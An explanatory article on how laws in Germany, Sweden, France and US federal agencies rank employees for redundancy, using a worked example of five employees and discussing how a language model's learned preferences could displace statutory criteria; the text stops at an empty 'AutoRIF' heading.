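# Training AI systems to apply statutory social-need criteria when ranking people

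## What it means for a law to rank people by need

Some laws require an employer, a housing office or a benefits agency to rank people by their personal circumstances. These laws apply when there is not enough for everyone, such as when a firm is cutting jobs or a city has more applicants than flats. Each law lists the facts that must count, called statutory criteria, which often include age, length of service and the number of people who live on the person's income. Employers and officials can now have a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, produce the ranking in seconds. Judging whether that ranking follows the law or some preference the model acquired in training requires knowing what a correct ranking would be.

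Suppose a firm must dismiss one of two employees who do the same work. A is 58, has six years' service and supports nobody else. B is 38, has four years' service and supports a spouse and three children. A will probably find it harder to get another job. If B goes, five people lose an income. Under a law that makes age, service and dependants count, the manager can't choose between them on personal preference alone. But the law may leave open how many years of age count as much as one child. A criterion's weight is how much one unit of it counts against one unit of another criterion.

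Three colleagues complete the example.

| Employee | Age | Years of service | Dependants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 6 | none |
| B | 38 | 4 | spouse and three children |
| C | 45 | 20 | none |
| D | 31 | 7 | one child (D is unmarried) |
| E | 27 | 2 | none |

The word "need" fits these facts only loosely. In *Desempleo y justicia local*, a study of how firms choose whom to lay off, Elster (2003) distinguishes merit, which concerns the past, from need, which concerns the present, and efficiency, which concerns the future. Having dependants is plainly a matter of need. Length of service is closer to merit, though it also protects older workers, who have the most trouble finding a new job. Engelstad (1998) points out in *The Significance of Seniority in Layoffs* that counting length of service does not help young people or single mothers. A law that counts both service and dependants therefore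 combines two ideas of fairness.

### Four forms of rule

The loosest form is a list of criteria without weights. In Germany, for example, an employer choosing whom to dismiss for redundancy must consider length of service, age, maintenance obligations and severe disability, but decides how to weigh them, as the law firm GÖRG explains in *Dismissal by reason of redundancy*.

A point scheme supplies the weights. It turns each criterion into points and ranks people by the sum:

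score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is a person's value on one criterion and each w is the weight of that criterion. The US Army used a scheme like this in 1945 to decide which soldiers went home first, and Elster notes that it gave points for both merit (combat medals) and need (marriage and children). An invented scheme for the five employees gives one point per year of age, one per year of service and five per dependant. C gets 65 points, A 64, B 62, D 43 and E 29. If the weight for dependants rises from five to six, B gets 66 points and moves from third place to first. The points per year can also vary within a criterion. In one case before the Bundesarbeitsgericht, Germany's Federal Labour Court, the scheme gave one point for each of the first ten years of service and two for every year after that.

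A fixed order uses no weights. It ranks people by one criterion and uses the next only to break ties, the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then by their second. In layoffs the first criterion is often ability, with length of service used for ties. Elster adds that employers measure ability so crudely that most workers come out equal, so length of service, the supposed tie-breaker, decides most of the ranking. If service came first and age second, the order here would be C, D, A, B, E, and B's four dependants would have no effect on it.

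The remaining form is a threshold, which gives priority to everyone on the right side of some line, whatever else is true of them. In a review of *Local Justice*, Elster's earlier book on such rules, the economist Alvin Roth (1993) describes the difference as one between selection, where an institution ranks people and hands out the good from the top until it runs out, and admission, where it serves everyone who meets a standard. Brazilian law, for instance, protects trade union officers from layoffs. Engelstad also reports that a large Norwegian bank exempted all its staff over 55 when it shed jobs. The bank's rule would keep A and leave the firm to choose among the other four by some other means.

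### Lawful rankings and dominance

If a law fixes the weight of every criterion, there is one correct order, apart from ties, but if it only lists the criteria, there are several. The point scheme above gave one order with C first and another with B first. Both look defensible, because a bare list of criteria doesn't specify whether a child counts as much as five years of service or six. The lawful rankings are all the orders of the same people that the law allows.

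Some rankings are still wrong whatever weights the criteria get. Every other employee is older than E and has served longer, and none has fewer dependants. One person dominates another when the first has at least as strong a claim on every criterion and a stronger claim on at least one, so A, B, C and D each dominate E. No weighting can rank E above any of them, provided that each criterion counts in a person's favour and E has no claim the table omits, such as a severe disability. E comes last in 24 of the 120 possible orders, so the other 96 are wrong.

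None of the remaining four dominates another, so all 24 orders are still possible. A is the oldest, C has the longest service and B has the most dependants, while D has a year more service than A, three years more than B, and a child where C has none. A point scheme is more restrictive. If each year of age, each year of service and each dependant carries a constant weight, only 14 of the 24 orders are possible, and D comes first in none of them. C is fourteen years older than D and has thirteen more years of service, so D can pass C only if a single child carries a very large weight, but that weight would put B, who has four dependants, even further ahead of D. D could come first only under a scale that jumps at points that favour D, such as one with a large bonus for the seventh year of service and another for the first dependant, but little for any further dependants. A court might well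 suspect that the employer had designed such a scale to favour D.

Courts do review the weights themselves, though sometimes leniently. In a 1999 judgment reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe, the Federal Labour Court applied the standard that governed dismissals from October 1996 to the end of 1998, under which only gross error made a selection unlawful. The court held that there was gross error only where the weighting of age, service and maintenance obligations lacked all balance. An employer who gave one point per year of service and a hundredth of a point per child would presumably fail even this test.

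### Who chooses the criteria, and who bends them

No fact about A or B settles whether age should count for more than having children. Elster uses the term "local justice" for the way institutions such as transplant teams, admissions offices and personnel departments share out scarce goods and unavoidable burdens. These institutions decide individual cases, but higher authorities often decide how much there is to share and which criteria are allowed. The criteria result from bargaining and legislation and differ from place to place.

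Engelstad compared layoffs in five countries. In Norway and the United States, where unions negotiate over who is laid off, length of service carries great weight; unions like a mechanical rule that treats their members alike. Germany and France wrote need into their social legislation after the Second World War. In those two countries, works councils or labour inspectors speak for the workforce. In surveys, 59% of Norwegians and 47% of Americans preferred length of service as the criterion, while 12% of Norwegians and 37% of Americans preferred productivity. The comparison shows that reasonable societies rank the same people differently, but five countries are too few to show that the form of bargaining causes the difference.

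People can even dispute whether a criterion should count for or against someone. Elster ends by recommending reverse seniority, under which the newest recruits are the last to be dismissed, arguing that long unemployment harms the young most. Under that rule E, whom the other four all dominate under the usual criteria, would have the safest job of the five.

Written criteria also protect people from abuse by whoever applies them. Unions in many countries pressed for seniority because foremen had abused their power to choose whom to lay off, and because firms tended to single out union activists. A rule should also be hard to game. Age and length of service are hard to fake, and Elster knew of no real case of workers manipulating a layoff rule. Waiting time turned out to be easier to manipulate. Roth mentions doctors who put fetuses on the transplant list so that they would build up waiting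 time and gain priority.

Yet officials rarely apply such rules to the letter. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) argues that nobody can remove the discretion of teachers, police officers and welfare workers who deal with the public face to face. Some situations are too complicated to reduce to a set of instructions. People also want public services to be compassionate as well as impartial, and to notice what is unusual about their case. Finally, discretion gives workers self-respect and encourages clients to believe that the worker can help them, which makes the system more legitimate. It is debatable how far these reasons apply to dismissals. Birth dates and years of service need little interpretation, so complexity is a weaker reason for discretion than it is in police work. But the case for compassion is just as strong, since A might be looking after a sick brother whom no statutory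 list counts.

Discretion also lets caseworkers consider who would benefit most, as well as who is in greatest need. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker with one housing place and two households. The official rule favours the household that is worse off. If need is unrelated to how much the place would help, the other household would gain more in half of such choices, so a caseworker who cares about results has a reason to override the rule. In the paper's records from a real homelessness service, however, overrides peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. Staffing and intake schedules may explain this pattern, but so might habits that have little to do with the households.

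### Preferences nobody wrote down

An employer who gives the ranking to a language model moves the discretion into the model. A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, and then train it further by rewarding answers that people, or other models, rate highly. Nobody enters a table of points for age or children. Prediction software already ranks people for housing services by their risk of chronic homelessness, as *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) recounts, but somebody chose that risk as the thing to predict, whereas nobody chose what a language model should favour when it compares A with B. The model will usually answer anyway, and over many such questions its answers may lean one way. This tendency to favour some people over others when no rule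 is given is called a learned preference.

There is good evidence that such tendencies have a structure. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave language models pairs of outcomes and recorded which one each model preferred. They then fitted a statistical model that assigns every outcome a utility, with some random spread, and predicts each choice from the difference between the two utilities. The fit was better for larger language models, and their preferences were less often circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). This has both an advantage and a drawback for legal purposes, because a model whose choices fit a stable set of utilities behaves rather like a point scheme, but one that no parliament has passed.

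Consistency still matters. If a model ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, no set of weights can explain its answers, and somebody's rank will depend on how the software breaks the cycle. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting such cycles before trusting a ranking, but acknowledges that the count cannot detect a judge who is consistently biased. A gap between a model's ranking and an official one does not prove that the model disregarded its instructions. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) found almost no correlation between the two for homeless households in St. Louis, but the instructions to the models did not include the official scoring rules.

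A developer can try to make a model follow the law by putting the rule in its instructions or by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. In fine-tuning, the developer might show the model thousands of invented workforces, each with a lawful ranking, and adjust its parameters until it is likely to produce rankings of that kind. Only tests can show whether this replaces the learned preference or just masks it. Pokharel and colleagues deliberately did not fine-tune their models, because many agencies lack the labelled examples, computing budget or permission to do so.

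### Faithful application

A model applies a law faithfully if it ranks people by the criteria the law sets, counts each criterion in the direction the law requires, keeps the weights within the range the law allows, and uses nothing the law excludes. It can fail by getting the facts wrong, getting the weights wrong, or considering facts that should play no part.

All three can produce the same list. In the scheme with six points per dependant, B leads with 66 points, ahead of C with 65 and A with 64. If the model overlooks one of B's children, B drops to 60 points and third place. If it counts all the children but gives each dependant five points, B has 62 and is also third. If it has the facts and the weights right but marks B down by three points for having a foreign-sounding name, B has 63 and is again third. In all three cases the manager sees the same ranking, and B loses the job if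 the firm is keeping only two people.

These errors need very different remedies. If a model misses a child, the remedy is more accurate reading. If it uses five points instead of six, it may need no correction, because both figures could be lawful under a law that leaves the weights open. Five is an error only if the law or the employer's own scheme prescribes six. Penalizing a foreign-sounding name is discrimination, and adjusting the points for children won't correct it.

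The facts a model must ignore depend on the law it is applying. Engelstad describes American layoff legislation as purely negative, in that it forbids discrimination by sex, race or age and otherwise leaves the choice to the employer. German law requires the employer to take age into account. A model that gives A credit for being 58 may therefore comply with the law in Germany but expose its user to a lawsuit in the United States. D's child counts under a law that lists dependants, but D's unmarried status may not. If a model's ranking of D reflects sympathy for single parents or disapproval of them, it could be using a fact the law does not allow.

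## Choosing whom to dismiss in Germany

Germany sets out its redundancy criteria in one sentence of statute and leaves most of the detail to employers, works councils and judges. The sentence is in section 1(3) of the Dismissal Protection Act, which the Bundesagentur für Arbeit reprints as *Kündigungsschutzgesetz (KSchG)*. Even where the job really has disappeared, a dismissal is unlawful if the employer did not take enough account of four criteria: length of service, age, maintenance obligations and severe disability. Maintenance obligations are family-law duties to support someone, usually a spouse or child. German lawyers call the choice of whom to dismiss social selection (*Sozialauswahl*). The Act protects anyone who has been with the firm for more than six months, so it covers all five employees in the example.

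The Act gives none of the four criteria priority. An employee can ask the employer for the reasons behind the selection, but in court has to prove the facts that make it unlawful.

In practice, the employer first works out which employees are comparable, then weighs the criteria among them, and finally exempts anyone the business has a legitimate interest in keeping.

### Who is compared with whom

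Points matter only between people who could do each other's jobs. In a 2011 judgment about a pet-food factory, the Bundesarbeitsgericht asked whether the employee whose job is being cut could take over the job of a colleague who is staying, given the employee's skills and the work the contract covers. The claimant, who operated production machines, wanted the firm to compare her with the workshop staff as well, but they were trained fitters and electricians, and she couldn't have done their repair work on the machines.

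The example assumes that all five do the same work. If C were the firm's only electrician and the other four were machine operators, cutting the electrician's job would mean that C would be dismissed despite twenty years' service, and E would stay. A car-parts supplier that cut 48 of its 509 jobs in 2010 sorted its staff into 51 comparison groups of about ten people each. With groups that small, the sorting can matter as much as the points.

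### Ranking the five employees

The point scheme used here comes from the same car-parts supplier, whose insolvency administrator agreed it with the works council, the elected body that represents a firm's employees. The Bundesarbeitsgericht reviewed the scheme in *6 AZR 854/11* (2013). Employees got one point for each completed year of age, up to 55 points. They got one point for each of the first ten years of service and two for each later year, up to 70 points. They also got eight points for being married and four for each child.

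| Employee | Age | Service | Spouse | Children | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 45 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| B | 38 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 62 |
| A | 55 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 61 |
| D | 31 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 42 |
| E | 27 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 29 |

A firm that has to dismiss three of the five would keep C and B. A loses by one point because age points are capped. Without the cap, A would have 64 points.

The sum leaves out severe disability because the example mentions none among the five, and also for a legal reason. An employer needs official consent before dismissing a severely disabled person, so that protection is separate from the ranking. Outside insolvency, the Act still requires the employer to count disability in the ranking. The supplier's scheme gave five points for disability, and more for higher degrees. Five more points would bring A to 66, ahead of B. But insolvency law lists only service, age and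 maintenance obligations, and the judges left open whether the disability points were allowed. Assuming those points did no harm, they found nothing wrong with the rest of the scheme.

Giving three points per child instead of four would put B at 59, below A. That would very probably still be lawful, because the court has accepted a scheme with the same effect. The pet-food factory used the same points for age, service and children but gave only four for a dependent spouse, which leaves B with 58 and A with 61. The judges called those weights balanced and thought they took enough account of young families.

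A 2006 points scheme, described in a judgment reproduced by Haufe, gave one point per year of age after 18, one and a half per year of service, five for a spouse and seven per child. In its training slides, dbb Detmold (2026), part of a union federation, attributes to the court a scheme that gives one point per year of age, two per year of service, eight for being married and five per child.

| Scheme | A | B | C | D | E | Order |
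|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-parts supplier, 2010 | 61 | 62 | 75 | 42 | 29 | C, B, A, D, E |
| Pet-food factory, 2008 | 61 | 58 | 75 | 42 | 29 | C, A, B, D, E |
| Agreement of 2006 | 49 | 52 | 57 | 30.5 | 12 | C, B, A, D, E |
| dbb Detmold slides | 70 | 69 | 85 | 50 | 31 | C, A, B, D, E |

The pet-food factory also gave single parents four extra points. If D is raising the child alone, D would have 46 points there, and the order would stay the same.

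Constant weights allow fourteen orders of these five people, but the four schemes produce only two of them. All four put C first, D fourth and E last, and they disagree only about A and B. Four schemes are a small sample, and German employers tend to copy schemes from one another. The supplier's points for age, service, marriage and children already appear in a works agreement of 1988, also reproduced by Haufe. That version counted service only up to the age of 55. A joined at 52 and would have got three points for service instead of six, trailing B by four points. Other schemes depart further from the pattern. *Punktetabellen für Sozialauswahl*, on the website of Universität Leipzig, includes one, taken from a judgment of 2000, that awards age points in bands. The twenty years between A and B are worth seven points there, as much as seven years' service, compared with seventeen points in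 the supplier's scheme.

Because the other four all dominate E, a firm can't keep E by changing the weights. To keep E, it has to argue that the others do different work or that it has a business reason for an exemption.

### How much room the employer has

An employer who sets the weights alone must take sufficient account of each criterion, and the word "sufficient" leaves some margin of judgment. If the employer agrees the weights with the works council, courts review them only for gross error under section 1(4) of the Act. According to the 2013 judgment, a scheme fails that test if it ignores a criterion or gives it clearly too little or too much importance. The works council has a say even when a scheme covers a single round of dismissals.

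The court also held that an employer using an agreed scheme may rely on the points total alone, without a final review of each individual case. A scheme may not add its own criteria. Extra facts can adjust the weight of a statutory criterion only if they bear directly on it. A's sick brother would therefore probably not count towards A's points, because German family law creates no duty to maintain a sibling.

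The employer has even more freedom if, when restructuring, it agrees with the works council on a list of the people to be dismissed. Under section 1(5), courts then presume that the business reasons are genuine and check the selection, including the choice of comparison group, only for gross error. This rule settled the dispute over points at the car-parts supplier. The claimant, a toolmaker, was on the list although he had 51 points and a colleague had 49. Two lower courts ruled in his favour, the second because the firm had broken its own scheme. The Bundesarbeitsgericht disagreed, holding that the parties who had written the scheme could depart from it in the list and that a gap of two points was not a gross error. It sent the case back for other reasons, including doubts about the firm's age groups.

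The administrator justified the choice by saying that the toolmaker's performance and attitude made him the easiest to do without. Attitude to work is not one of the four criteria. Performance can count in the third step, but that step is for keeping people the firm needs, not for picking out the person it values least. A court that looks only for gross error in the result may never have to examine such a reason.

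Arithmetic mistakes often do the employer no harm either. In the pet-food case, the claimant may have had a child whom the firm failed to count because it took the number of children from her tax card. The Act counts the duty to maintain a child even if the card does not show it. With the missing four points, she would have had slightly more than the first colleague who kept a job. The judges still considered the dismissal lawful because the firm had taken sufficient account of the criteria. The result is hard on her, but it follows from the margin of judgment. If the law accepts either order for two people who are nearly level, a small error that swaps them still leaves the firm with a lawful choice. Using tax cards was not unusual. In a 2012 case reproduced by Omnilex (2012), the scheme gave five points for each child on the card.

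A larger scoring error can lead an employer to dismiss the wrong person. In a table of four employees, the teaching slides from dbb Detmold give a married father of three, aged 31 with two years' service, a total of 43 points. That total counts his age, service and marriage but omits his children. By the slides' own weights he should have 58, five more than a severely disabled colleague who appears above him.

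The court went furthest in *6 AZR 32/22* (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2022), where the employer had made no social selection at all. An insolvent firm was closing and had to dismiss everyone, but five of its ten remaining valve fitters could stay six months longer to finish outstanding orders. The administrator had thought social selection pointless because everyone had to go. The claimant was born in 1975, had worked there since 1992 and was married with two children. One of the five who stayed was born in 1990, had joined in 2012 and was married with one child. The claimant therefore had the stronger claim to stay on age, length of service and number of dependants.

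The court held that the administrator should have made a selection, but the claimant still lost. If he had chosen properly, the extra place could have gone to another fitter, who was seven years older than the claimant and had seven more years' service, but was unmarried and had one child. The additional years of age and service are worth 21 points under the supplier's scheme, against 12 for the claimant's wife and second child. The judges described the difference in need as small and the choice as defensible. The employer didn't have to show that it was the only lawful choice, and it didn't matter that he had reached it purely by chance.

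German courts decide whether the claimant's dismissal can stand, without approving the whole ranking. The firm won even though it had put the man born in 1990 ahead of the claimant, which no weighting could justify. That standard is too low for judging a language model, because a model that ranks people at random will also produce some dismissals that a court would uphold. The courts' leniency is limited by discrimination law, which also applies to dismissals. An employer who marked B down for a foreign-sounding name could hardly defend it by pointing out that A and B were nearly level.

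### Exemptions and age groups

In the third step, the employer can exempt people from the selection if keeping them is in the legitimate interest of the business. The Act mentions their knowledge, skills and performance, and the need to secure a balanced staff structure. Firms use the second ground to divide their workforce into age groups.

The pet-food factory had four age groups among its production staff: 25 to 34 (23%), 35 to 44 (34%), 45 to 54 (32%), and 55 and over (11%). The firm spread the dismissals over the groups in the same proportions and applied the point scheme only within each group. According to the lists it gave the court, it would otherwise have lost more than half of its staff aged 25 to 35 and kept almost nobody under 30.

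Age groups can reverse the order set by the points. D and E would be in the youngest group and A in the oldest. If A had the fewest points among a dozen colleagues over 55, A would be dismissed with 61 points, while D might stay with 42. The court accepts this, but it requires the groups to serve their purpose and doesn't allow a firm to draw them arbitrarily or to target particular people.

The car-parts supplier failed that test. Its toolmakers and maintenance mechanics formed one comparison group of 22 people, which it split into five age groups although it planned only four dismissals. None of the four came from the youngest or oldest group, so the age structure shifted. A firm that makes many dismissals within one comparison group is presumed to have a legitimate interest in using age groups. Otherwise it must explain in detail what harm it would suffer without them.

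A model that only adds up points would get these cases wrong, and so would a test that treats the point totals as the answer. Whether A or D should be dismissed first also depends on whether the firm uses age groups and whether those groups are valid.

### When more age means less need

All the schemes so far give employees more protection as they get older, at least up to a cap. On 8 December 2022 the Federal Labour Court ruled (6 AZR 31/22) that age can also reduce an employee's protection. As Simmons & Simmons explain in *Age as ambivalent criterion in social selection* (2023), the judges called age an "ambivalent" criterion. Older employees usually need more protection, but those who will soon have a full pension have another source of income. An employer may therefore count age against an employee who already draws an old-age pension without deductions, or who can do so within two years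 of the planned end of the job.

The claimant in that case was born in 1957 and had been with the firm since 1972, as ADVANT Beiten report in *Social selection* (2023). When the firm became insolvent, the administrator selected her because, according to Bird & Bird, she was the only person in her comparison group who could soon claim an old-age pension. The court allowed him to consider this, but held her first dismissal invalid because he had considered nothing else, not even her 48 years of service. A second dismissal, issued when the whole firm was closing, was valid.

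The one exception is the pension for severely disabled people, which the employer may not count in this way. This pension starts earlier than others, so without the exception, a disability that the Act counts in someone's favour would make their age count against them sooner.

A is 58 and nowhere near a full pension, so the ruling doesn't change the table. If A were 66 and everything else stayed the same, the supplier's scheme would still give A 61 points, because the age points stop at 55. An employer who used the ruling could give A far fewer, perhaps even fewer than D. A would also no longer dominate E. A would still have four more years of service, but E could now rank higher on age, and neither has dependants to settle the matter. The ruling permits this but doesn't require it, so another employer could still treat A as the person most in need of protection, and that ranking might well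 be lawful too.

Caps and bands already make the protection a scheme gives for age level off among older employees. Since the ruling, age can also start to count against an employee, from a date that depends on their pension record. A model that has learned from thousands of examples that older employees deserve more protection would handle A correctly at 58 but could miss a lawful option at 66. The employer has to know when each person's full pension starts as well as their date of birth.

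### The objection from age discrimination

European law forbids age discrimination in employment, but German law gives a 58-year-old more protection than a 27-year-old because of age. The Bundesarbeitsgericht accepts that this is direct unequal treatment of the young but considers it justified, and it explained why in the pet-food case.

Directive 2000/78/EC allows a member state to treat people differently by age if the difference serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means to it. The aim must be in the public interest, for example in employment policy, so an employer's wish to save money wouldn't qualify. The directive expressly mentions special conditions for dismissal that protect younger or older workers. The court found that the German rule aims to protect older people because they have poor prospects if they lose their jobs. Age is only a rough guide to those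 prospects, but any forecast of how long someone will be out of work has to rely on probabilities, and the judges saw no milder means that would protect older workers equally well. Programmes against long-term unemployment and the ban on age discrimination in hiring don't remove employers' doubts about what older applicants can do.

Critics cited in the judgment questioned the premise that older people have poorer job prospects. They pointed to the employment rate of people over 50 and to figures showing that older people stayed unemployed about as long as others. The judges replied that the employment rate is little guide to the prospects of somebody who loses a job late in life. That is a good answer to the first statistic but a weaker one to the second, because the length of unemployment bears directly on the chance of finding work again. The court could have added that the unemployment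 figures may miss people who give up looking or retire early. Instead, it appealed to general experience and called the link between age and poor prospects empirically indisputable.

Another objection is that older workers benefit twice, since they also tend to have longer service. The court answered that the service criterion has its own purpose, rewarding loyalty to the firm, and that the two criteria sometimes favor different workers. C, for example, is thirteen years younger than A but has fourteen more years of service.

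Without any points for age, the supplier's scheme gives C 30 points, B 24, D 11, A 6 and E 2. E still comes last, because two years of service and no dependants would earn few points under any scheme. The age criterion disadvantages D, aged 31, who would otherwise rank above A. The effect on the workforce as a whole can be much larger, as the pet-food factory's figures show, and the court relies on age groups to correct it. But the Act permits age groups without requiring them, so a firm that would rather not use them can let the dismissals fall mostly on its youngest staff.

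### Artificial intelligence in social selection

Rass's *Die Sozialauswahl bei betriebsbedingter Kündigung*, a legal monograph from the early years of personnel databases, tried to develop social selection criteria suited to data processing. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide by the German digital industry association, lists support for social selection among the possible uses of AI, along with calculating severance pay and drafting dismissal letters. There appears to be no public record of a German employer using a language model for social selection, and no published test of how well a model would do it.

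Once a firm has an agreed scheme, a spreadsheet can add up the points reliably, so the firm doesn't need a language model for the arithmetic. A model might be more useful for related tasks, such as comparing job descriptions to find out who could replace whom, or identifying from a personnel file that an employee supports a child who is missing from the payroll data. Mistakes in these tasks are also harder to see.

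The risk is greatest if a manager gives the model the five personnel files and simply asks whom to dismiss. Any sensible weighting puts C first and E last, and the model will probably do the same. But the law leaves the choice between A and B open, so the model's learned preference would decide it. The works council has the same say over a scheme drawn up with AI as over any other, as the Works Constitution Act has stated expressly since 2021, but it cannot examine weights that nobody has written down. If B then asked for the reasons behind the selection, the manager might not be able to give them.

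According to an interview in the trade journal Arbeit und Arbeitsrecht (*Die Letztentscheidung muss zwingend ein Mensch treffen*, 2026), a human must make the final decision, and European rules on automated decisions support this. Requiring a human decision may achieve less than it seems to. German courts don't require a separate look at each case once an agreed scheme has produced its totals, so a manager may see little reason to question a ranking that looks like the result of such a scheme.

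## The same employees under Swedish, French and US federal rules

All four German schemes protect C most and E least, but the same five people rank quite differently under other laws. In Sweden, the ranking depends almost entirely on length of service. French employers must also consider how well each person works, and US federal agencies now rank mainly by performance ratings.

### Sweden

When a Swedish employer cuts jobs for lack of work, the employees with the shortest service go first. Section 22 of the Government of Sweden's *Employment Protection Act* (1982) counts their total time with the employer and favors the older person if two have equal service. The five employees would lose their jobs in the order E, B, A, D, C. B would go second, although only C has more points under the German car-parts supplier's scheme, because the Swedish rule doesn't count B's spouse and three children.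 A's age doesn't help, because nobody else has exactly six years' service.

A model can apply this rule with little more than the five start dates, but it can still get the order wrong. Under the Act, employees who transfer between companies in the same corporate group keep their earlier service. If B had spent three years at a sister company before transferring, B would have seven years of service, the same as D, and would rank ahead of D because B is older. B would then be fourth to go instead of second.

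Before drawing up the list, the employer may exempt up to three people it considers particularly important to the business. This changes little in a firm with hundreds of staff. But if these five were the whole workforce and the employer had to dismiss three, it could lawfully keep any two by exempting them.

Employees with reduced working capacity whose employer has given them special duties also have priority, unless keeping them would cause serious inconvenience. Employees lose the protection of the priority rules when they turn 69.

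Employers and unions can replace the statutory order by collective agreement. According to Verksamt, an official Swedish website for businesses, most central agreements let the employer negotiate the order with the local union. A model that applied section 22 exactly could therefore produce the wrong ranking if it wasn't given the agreement.

### France

The French list resembles the German one but adds professional qualities. Under the Labour Code article reproduced in French Business Law's *Article L1233-5*, an employer making collective redundancies sets the criteria after consulting the elected staff committee, unless a collective agreement sets them. The criteria must include family responsibilities, especially those of single parents, length of service, professional qualities, and any characteristics that make it particularly hard to find new work, such as disability or age. The article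 introduces the list with *notamment* ("in particular"), which suggests that French employers, unlike German ones, can add their own criteria.

The criteria apply among employees with comparable qualifications for the job, according to Soulier Avocats' *Licenciements pour motif économique*. D's place may depend on whether D is raising the child alone, but being unmarried isn't itself a criterion.

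Ranking the five also requires information about their work. Suppose their last three annual ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 4, 4, 4 for A; 4, 3, 3 for B; 3, 3, 3 for C; 5, 4, 4 for D; and 5, 5, 4 for E. An invented French scheme might give two points per dependant, two more for raising a child alone, half a point per year of service, six points for being over 50, and the sum of the three ratings for professional qualities. If D is a single parent, the totals are as follows.

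| Employee | Family | Service | Hard to re-employ | Ratings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 21 |
| D | 4 | 3.5 | 0 | 13 | 20.5 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 15 |

CMS's *Critères d’ordre des licenciements* notes that the employer may favour one criterion, but the statutory article requires it to take all the others into account. This gives the employer wide discretion over the ranking. Doubling the points for family puts B first with 28, and doubling those for service puts C first with 29. Doubling the ratings puts D first with 33.5 and C last with 28, one point behind E. An employer that used only the ratings would break the law, even if its written scheme mentioned the other three criteria.

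The other four employees all dominate E under the German criteria. French law counts ratings, and E has the best of the five, so nobody dominates E under the French criteria and E can overtake C.

French courts closely check how employers apply the criteria, according to CMS, though Soulier Avocats add that judges should not substitute their own assessment for the employer's. According to French Business Law's *Article L1233-6 of the French Labour Code*, the criteria can't prioritize employees for dismissal solely because they receive benefits for life, such as a pension. German law has a similar limit on counting an imminent pension.

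### US federal agencies

When a US federal agency cuts jobs in a "reduction in force", it ranks the affected employees on a retention register. According to the Office of Personnel Management's (OPM) *Reduction in Force* (2026), Congress named four factors for these rankings in 1944: tenure (the type of appointment), veterans' preference, length of service and performance ratings. Dependants and age are not among them. The statute requires that each factor be given "due effect" but leaves the details to OPM, which changed the order of the factors in 2026.

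The old rules still applied to the 2025 layoffs. Under them, retention depended heavily on tenure, veterans' preference and length of service, according to Tully Legal's *What Federal Employees Need to Know About OPM’s New RIF and Appeals Rules*. Good ratings counted as extra years of service. OPM objected that an agency could lose a high performer and keep a weaker colleague who had been there longer.

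OPM's director, Kupor (2026), explains the new rules in *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force*. They apply to notices that agencies issue from 2 September 2026. Employees in the competitive service, the main civil service, go on one register, and those in the excepted service, which has separate hiring rules, go on another. On each register, employees get seven points for each 5 among their last three ratings, five for each 4, three for each 3 and none for anything lower. Veterans get three extra points, or five if they have a service-connected disability of at least 30%. Tenure subgroup breaks ties, then the date from which the employee's service counts.

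If all five are in the competitive service and none is a veteran, E gets 19 points, D 17, A 15, B 11 and C 9. C would lose their job first, although C's job is the safest under the German schemes and the Swedish Act. With identical ratings, the order from safest to least safe would be C, D, A, B, E, as in Sweden. A model given only the five employees' ages, service and dependants couldn't rank them under this rule and should request the missing facts.

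The rule change matters a great deal to veterans. The statute, as OPM summarised it in March 2026, entitles veterans to be kept ahead of other competing employees unless their performance is "unacceptable". If C is a veteran, C would come first on that reading. Under the new rules C gets 12 points, enough to pass B but not A, D or E. In Kupor's own worked example, a non-veteran with 19 points ranks above a disabled veteran with 18. It isn't obvious that a few extra points for veterans satisfy the statute, and a model told to apply the statute might rank C differently from one told to apply the regulation.

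Performance ratings are also easier to manipulate than start dates, and the new rules give managers' judgments more influence. According to FedManager's *OPM Releases New Guidance as It Plans to Take Over Certain Employee Appeals*, Kupor has written that the system works only if the ratings are honest. OPM says it has built in safeguards against manipulating ratings to target individuals. But OPM now also decides employees' appeals, and according to NADO's *OPM Finalizes Rules Broadening Reduction in Force Authority*, employees can no longer take its final decision to the federal appeals court that used to review these cases.

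Some employees are never ranked. An agency may keep an employee in an initial probationary period while it releases someone with decades of service. An agency that abolishes every position in a competitive area (the part of the agency within which employees compete to stay) doesn't have to rank anyone.

### Four laws, four rankings

| Law | Order, safest job first | Who stays if three must go |
|---|---|---|
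| Germany, car-parts supplier's scheme | C, B, A, D, E | C and B |
| Sweden, section 22 | C, D, A, B, E | C and D |
| France, invented scheme | A, D, B, C, E | A and D |
| US federal agencies, invented ratings | E, D, A, B, C | E and D |

The people are the same in every row, so a model that follows the law should change its ranking when the statute in its instructions is replaced by one that ranks them differently. If it put B second under all four laws, it would probably be following a learned preference for parents, which happens to agree with the German scheme. With identical ratings, the Swedish and US rules give the same order, so the ranking should not change between those two. A test that changes the statute therefore needs people whom the laws rank differently, and it needs to check that the new order is correct under the new statute.

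### When the facts are wrong

A model can apply the right rule correctly and still produce an unlawful ranking if the personnel file is wrong. Suppose D's file shows a 3 for the year in which D received a 5. Under the US rules, D's score falls from 17 to 13, below A's 15, and D loses the job if only two can stay. If the file showed a 4 instead, D would tie with A at 15 and stay ahead because of longer service. An agency that discovers an error must correct it and any action that resulted from it.

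German courts may uphold a dismissal despite a scoring error if the two employees being compared had nearly equal scores. In Sweden, if the only objection to a dismissal is that the employer got the order wrong, the dismissal stands but the employer has to pay damages. So a wrong fact makes a ranking unlawful only if it leads to an order that the law doesn't allow, and even then the employee may not get the job back.

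### AutoRIF

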